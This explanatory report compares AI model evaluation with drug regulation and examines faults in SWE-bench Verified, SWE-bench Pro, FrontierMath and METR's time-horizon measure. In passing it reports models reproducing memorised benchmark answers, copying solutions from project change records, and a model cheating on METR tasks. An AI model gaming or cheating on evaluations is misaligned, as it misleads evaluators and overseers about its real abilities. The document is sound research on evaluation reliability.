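Common standards are weaker in AI evaluation than in medicine, so institutes are still freer to differ from one another. The network's guidance helps evaluators choose among existing tests. Unlike ICH's guidelines, it does not specify which tests a developer should run, so a developer that skips one breaks no common rule.

The institutes in the pilot examined each other's raw output until they understood why their results differed, which the FDA and the EMA seldom have reason to do. An outsider who has only the system card can at best repeat the arithmetic of the developer's own tests, like a drug assessor who has only a printed summary. For this reason, Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluation data and code be released securely to others.

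The two systems differ most in the final decision. Five authorities considered one trial of lecanemab, and two of them at first refused the drug. For an AI model, usually only the developer decides on release, so nobody could calculate a concordance rate like the 92% for the FDA and the EMA. An institute that finds a serious problem can tell the developer, and perhaps its own government, but has to rely on one of them to act. In May 2026 Axios reported that the White House was considering clearance of new models before release. If that happened, CAISI's voluntary tests might become the basis for an official decision, and developers would take more interest in how CAISI runs them.

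### Common tests or private ones

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) makes the fullest argument for letting the institutes write the common rules, based on their technical staff and their standing as public bodies. It argues that common standards give companies clear guidance and provide a comparable baseline for evaluations. It draws on Peter Cihon's 2019 study *Standards for AI Governance*, which found that existing work on AI standards mainly served market efficiency and ethics and might not be enough to encourage responsible deployment.

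The paper also describes the trade-offs of each way of organising the work. A small group of like-minded governments can move quickly and has the expertise, but countries outside it have little reason to regard its rules as their own. A worldwide body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has the legitimacy but usually revises a standard only every five years, which is a long time for AI. The network is a group of the first kind, and China is not a member.

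Paskov and colleagues also argue that if a test runs anywhere without much extra work, governments and outside evaluators with small budgets can check a developer's claims themselves without building their own tests. This is the argument for Inspect, which may let an institute such as Kenya's run tests it could otherwise only read about. Common tests also make results comparable over time and between models, which a government needs to know whether the next model is more dangerous than the last.

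However, developers can train for a test that everyone knows, on purpose or by accident. Benchmark questions leak into training text, and scores then rise without any gain in ability. The network acknowledges this in its guidance and suggests keeping questions or answers private. It also tells evaluators to consider whether others have already reported results on a benchmark, because earlier results help to validate new ones. Both suggestions are sensible, but a benchmark can rarely satisfy both for long.

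The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for shared principles of disclosure so that others can interpret and compare results. According to UK AISI's account of the paper, evaluators should still withhold test material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyber attacks and on ways around a model's safeguards, because publishing it could help attackers as well as spoil the test. Outsiders will therefore be least able to check the evaluations on the gravest risks.

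NIST has begun to combine the two approaches. In 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that work with both images and text. CDO Magazine reports that NIST gives all participants the same data, scoring methods and measures, and keeps the test data out of training. Developers therefore cannot tune their models to the test, and their results remain comparable.

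Hiding a common test from developers protects it against cheating, but not against mistakes in the test itself. If NIST's questions are badly chosen, or its scoring program misreads answers, every model gets a wrong score and nobody outside NIST has the material to notice. Guarding against such mistakes requires a second test written by different people.

Even rough second tests are useful. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten institutes run the common test and all find nothing because it cannot detect some dangerous ability. If three of them also run their own tests, each with only a 30% chance of revealing the ability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. This assumes that the three tests are independent, and the other institutes benefit only if the one that finds the ability tells them.

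Private tests have drawbacks too. If each of the three also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. A developer accused on the basis of a test it is not allowed to see can fairly complain, and companies could use that complaint to dismiss true findings. In the pilot, the institutes resolved their differences by showing one another the code and transcripts. Another member of the network could examine a disputed private test in the same way, without passing it to the developer.

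The case against repetition is also weaker than in medicine. A second run of a maths benchmark harms nobody and costs little, and in the pilot it exposed a fault within weeks. The expensive part of AI evaluation is writing a good test, especially one that needs biologists or security experts. Writing all their own tests would therefore burden small institutes most, and setting up a common test independently, before seeing anyone else's result, would burden them least. An institute with a larger staff, such as the British or American one, can write its own tests and keep them private until it has used them.

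## Faults in tests and contractors that AI evaluations shared

The fault in Singapore's maths score lasted only weeks, because two other institutes were running the same test with their own programs. For most AI benchmarks, one group writes the questions and the only grading program, and every developer reports scores using them. In 2026 evaluators corrected or withdrew several measures that the whole field had relied on, and most of the faults had lasted a year or more.

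### A coding test that failed correct answers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI models can repair real software. It uses reports of faults that programmers had already fixed in 12 public projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own repair. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the repair must pass both. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second checks that the repair has broken nothing else.

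Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a fairer version. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers across the industry reported their models' scores on it.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults.

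| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the description never mentions | 35.5% | The tests call a new function by a name that the model could only guess |
| The tests cover more than the description asks for | 18.8% | The description reports one fault, but the tests check the repair of three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass them only by luck or by already knowing the answer, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. The best models were at 81%, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

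Some models had memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them it recalled the software release that had introduced a feature the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. Each reproduced some official fixes or exact details of problem descriptions. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, another model checked the strongest examples for leaks, and researchers read the ones that OpenAI published.

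Three competing companies had the same problem because the benchmark came from public code, which many developers use for training. The two faults also partly hid each other, since unfair tests lowered scores while memorisation raised them.

OpenAI audited only the problems that models often failed, where it could expect to find tests that were too strict. Tests loose enough to pass a wrong repair would more likely be among the 362 problems it did not audit, which o3 solved reliably.

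The faults remained in the tests for 18 months after the cleaned version appeared, and many probably date from the 2023 original. Anyone could read the tests, whereas GVK's falsified records were hidden. But checking the tests properly took six engineers per problem, and developers had little reason to pay for that while scores were still rising.

### The replacement was also broken

There was a second coding test, SWE-bench Pro, which uses longer and more realistic tasks. Frontier models at first passed only 23.3% of its 731 public tasks, while models of about the same generation were passing three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. The gap could have led someone to question Verified, the older test, but it could also be explained by Pro being harder by design. One test can be used to check another only if someone knows how far apart their scores should be.

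In February 2026 OpenAI told other developers to switch to Pro. It withdrew that advice in July in a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in its original software, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and had to form their own opinion before they saw the program's analysis. They found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers chose overly loose tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents.

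OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed broken ones making up at least a tenth of the set. Loose tests can explain some of these passes, and knowledge of the official solution may explain others. The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no such review.

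The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped Pro before OpenAI acted. Artificial Analysis had looked at how models got their answers in its own runs, and found that some copied solutions from the record of past changes that came with each project, without solving the task. This fault was separate from what OpenAI found.

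Sharing a test helped the correction here, because one audit showed every developer that scores on it were unreliable. But sharing also spread the mistake, because in February OpenAI advised the field to use another test, which it had checked for leaked answers but not yet audited in the same depth. It withdrew the advice about five months later.

### Wrong answers in a private mathematics test

FrontierMath avoids leaked answers by keeping almost all its questions secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produced it as a contractor. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see most of the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch may test any model on these problems but may not share the questions without OpenAI's written permission.

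More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, each of which has one answer that a program can check. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that other experts had reviewed every problem, and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one in 20. They considered this rate comparable with that of other major benchmarks.

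Epoch's changelog shows a few corrections over the following year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a faulty grading program for one of the hardest problems and a faulty question for another. Epoch also corrected one of the few public problems, on which it had marked several models wrong for correctly answering the question as written. That problem was in a set dated February 2025, so the mistake was probably public for about 11 months.

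A full review followed. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted check had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count, after human review, was higher. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The earlier estimate of one in 20 came from a smaller set and may have used a looser definition of error, but neither difference easily explains such a large gap.

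The errors had gone uncorrected for up to 19 months, partly because they had little effect at first. When the benchmark came out, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems, so an error in the answer key almost never caused a correct answer to be marked wrong. The errors mattered more as the models improved. If every error caused a correct answer to be rejected, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the old version. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

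Epoch found that scores rose for all models but their ranking stayed similar. FrontierMath had therefore been mostly reliable for choosing between two models, but people who used it to judge how close AI was to research mathematics had underestimated its progress. Safety thresholds depend on such estimates of absolute ability.

Solving the problems independently would very likely have caught these errors sooner. A mathematician who solves a problem without seeing the official answer will notice when the two answers differ, whereas a reviewer who reads the author's solution can make the same mistake. But Epoch had published only 12 problems, which kept the rest hidden from the models and also from most of the people who might have checked them. SWE-bench Verified was public, and its faults lasted almost exactly as long, so a test needs somebody responsible for checking it whether or not it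 is public.

Epoch published the corrected version only a month after its warning about the errors. Because it runs the tests itself, it could replace the scores of many models at once. It cannot change the old scores that others have already quoted.

### A yardstick with 31 long tasks

METR is a non-profit research group that tests advanced AI models, often before release. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a task, records how long they take, and then has the model attempt it. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean the model can work alone for two hours.

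To find that length, METR assumes that the chance of success p falls with the length of the task t along a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best fit each model's successes and failures.

METR's results are widely used. Epoch AI republishes them on its benchmark site as *METR Time Horizons*, and forecasters extend the curve to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's work. Those forecasts depend on how the newest models do on long tasks, of which METR has few. Its current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software, and METR (2026) states that only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. People have been timed completing only five of those 31, and the times for the rest are estimates. None of the 31 is longer than 30 hours.

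METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The table gives a rough calculation of the effect by applying METR's formula to three values in that range, using the slope inferred from METR's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 (β of about 0.59).

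| If the 50% time horizon is | Chance of success on a 16-hour task | Chance of success on a 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 41% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 41% |
| 55 hours | 68% | 59% |

The horizon grows more than sixfold from the top row to the bottom, but the success rate on either kind of task changes by only 27 percentage points. With 31 tasks, chance can move a success rate of 50% by about 18 points in either direction. The shorter tasks help to fix the curve only if it has the shape METR assumes. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

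### What moves the result

METR has published an unusually frank account of how much its own choices affect its results. These are some of the effects it reports.

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| New and revised tasks, January 2026 | GPT-5 rose by 55%; the first GPT-4 fell by 35% |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9 |
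| Treating no task as longer than eight hours | Recent models fell by 10–15% |

In the third row, a model got a lower score despite doing better on easy tasks. An occasional failure on an easy task makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% later. METR (2026) traces the drop in the second row almost entirely to a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well.

METR also found faults in its tasks. When it enlarged the set in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Together, the removed and revised tasks made up 40% of the original set, close to the share in FrontierMath, though some revisions changed only the estimate of how long a person would need to finish the task.

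METR's program also contained a mistake until 3 March 2026. It included a term that penalised steep curves, which made the time horizons of recent models too long. The correction cut them by up to 20%. The error had probably been there since METR introduced the measure a year earlier. An outsider could have found it, because METR publishes its analysis code and data. It may have lasted because it was small compared with an uncertainty interval that runs from half the estimate to double it.

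The largest effect comes from deciding what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks (METR, 2026). Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The interval around the 71-hour figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged the model partly by scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's evidence.

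### Which conclusions still hold

The long-run trend is the safest to rely on, because it covers tasks from a few seconds to many hours, so a twofold error at one end hardly changes its slope. METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, a doubling about every seven months, stayed the same after METR changed the tasks.

The recent trend is less certain. Since 2024 the doubling time was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. Most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and if METR's staff have consistently misjudged them, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong in either direction. METR (2026) adds that one widely discussed forecast, the AI Futures model, can put the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on how fast growth accelerates. There is little data on that acceleration, and more results from a nearly exhausted set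 of tasks would not add much.

Comparing the newest models with one another, or with a fixed safety limit, is weaker still. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus answered the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who feared that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Wildeford had a point, since a test on which the best models score near the maximum cannot measure how far their abilities exceed it. For the same reason, the graph alone cannot justify either alarm or calm about such a model.

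One limit of the measure is that its results depend on the kind of task tested. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI points out that a version based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days.

A second group could check the measure more directly by using its own long software tasks. This would be expensive for an AI test but much cheaper than a drug trial. Having three professionals attempt each of the 26 untimed long tasks would take at least 624 hours, or nearly four months of one person's work, although some of these tasks may be untimed because nobody could finish them.

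Readers of METR's live page see its corrections immediately, but a forecast fitted to the old values doesn't change until someone refits it.

METR now also uses more of the same software as other evaluators. In January 2026 it replaced its own testing software with Inspect, the British institute's program, which Epoch also uses, according to its changelog. Before switching, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one, probably because of differences in prompts and tools. The gaps were small, but an evaluator that had only ever used Inspect could not have found them, because it would have had no second program to compare it with.
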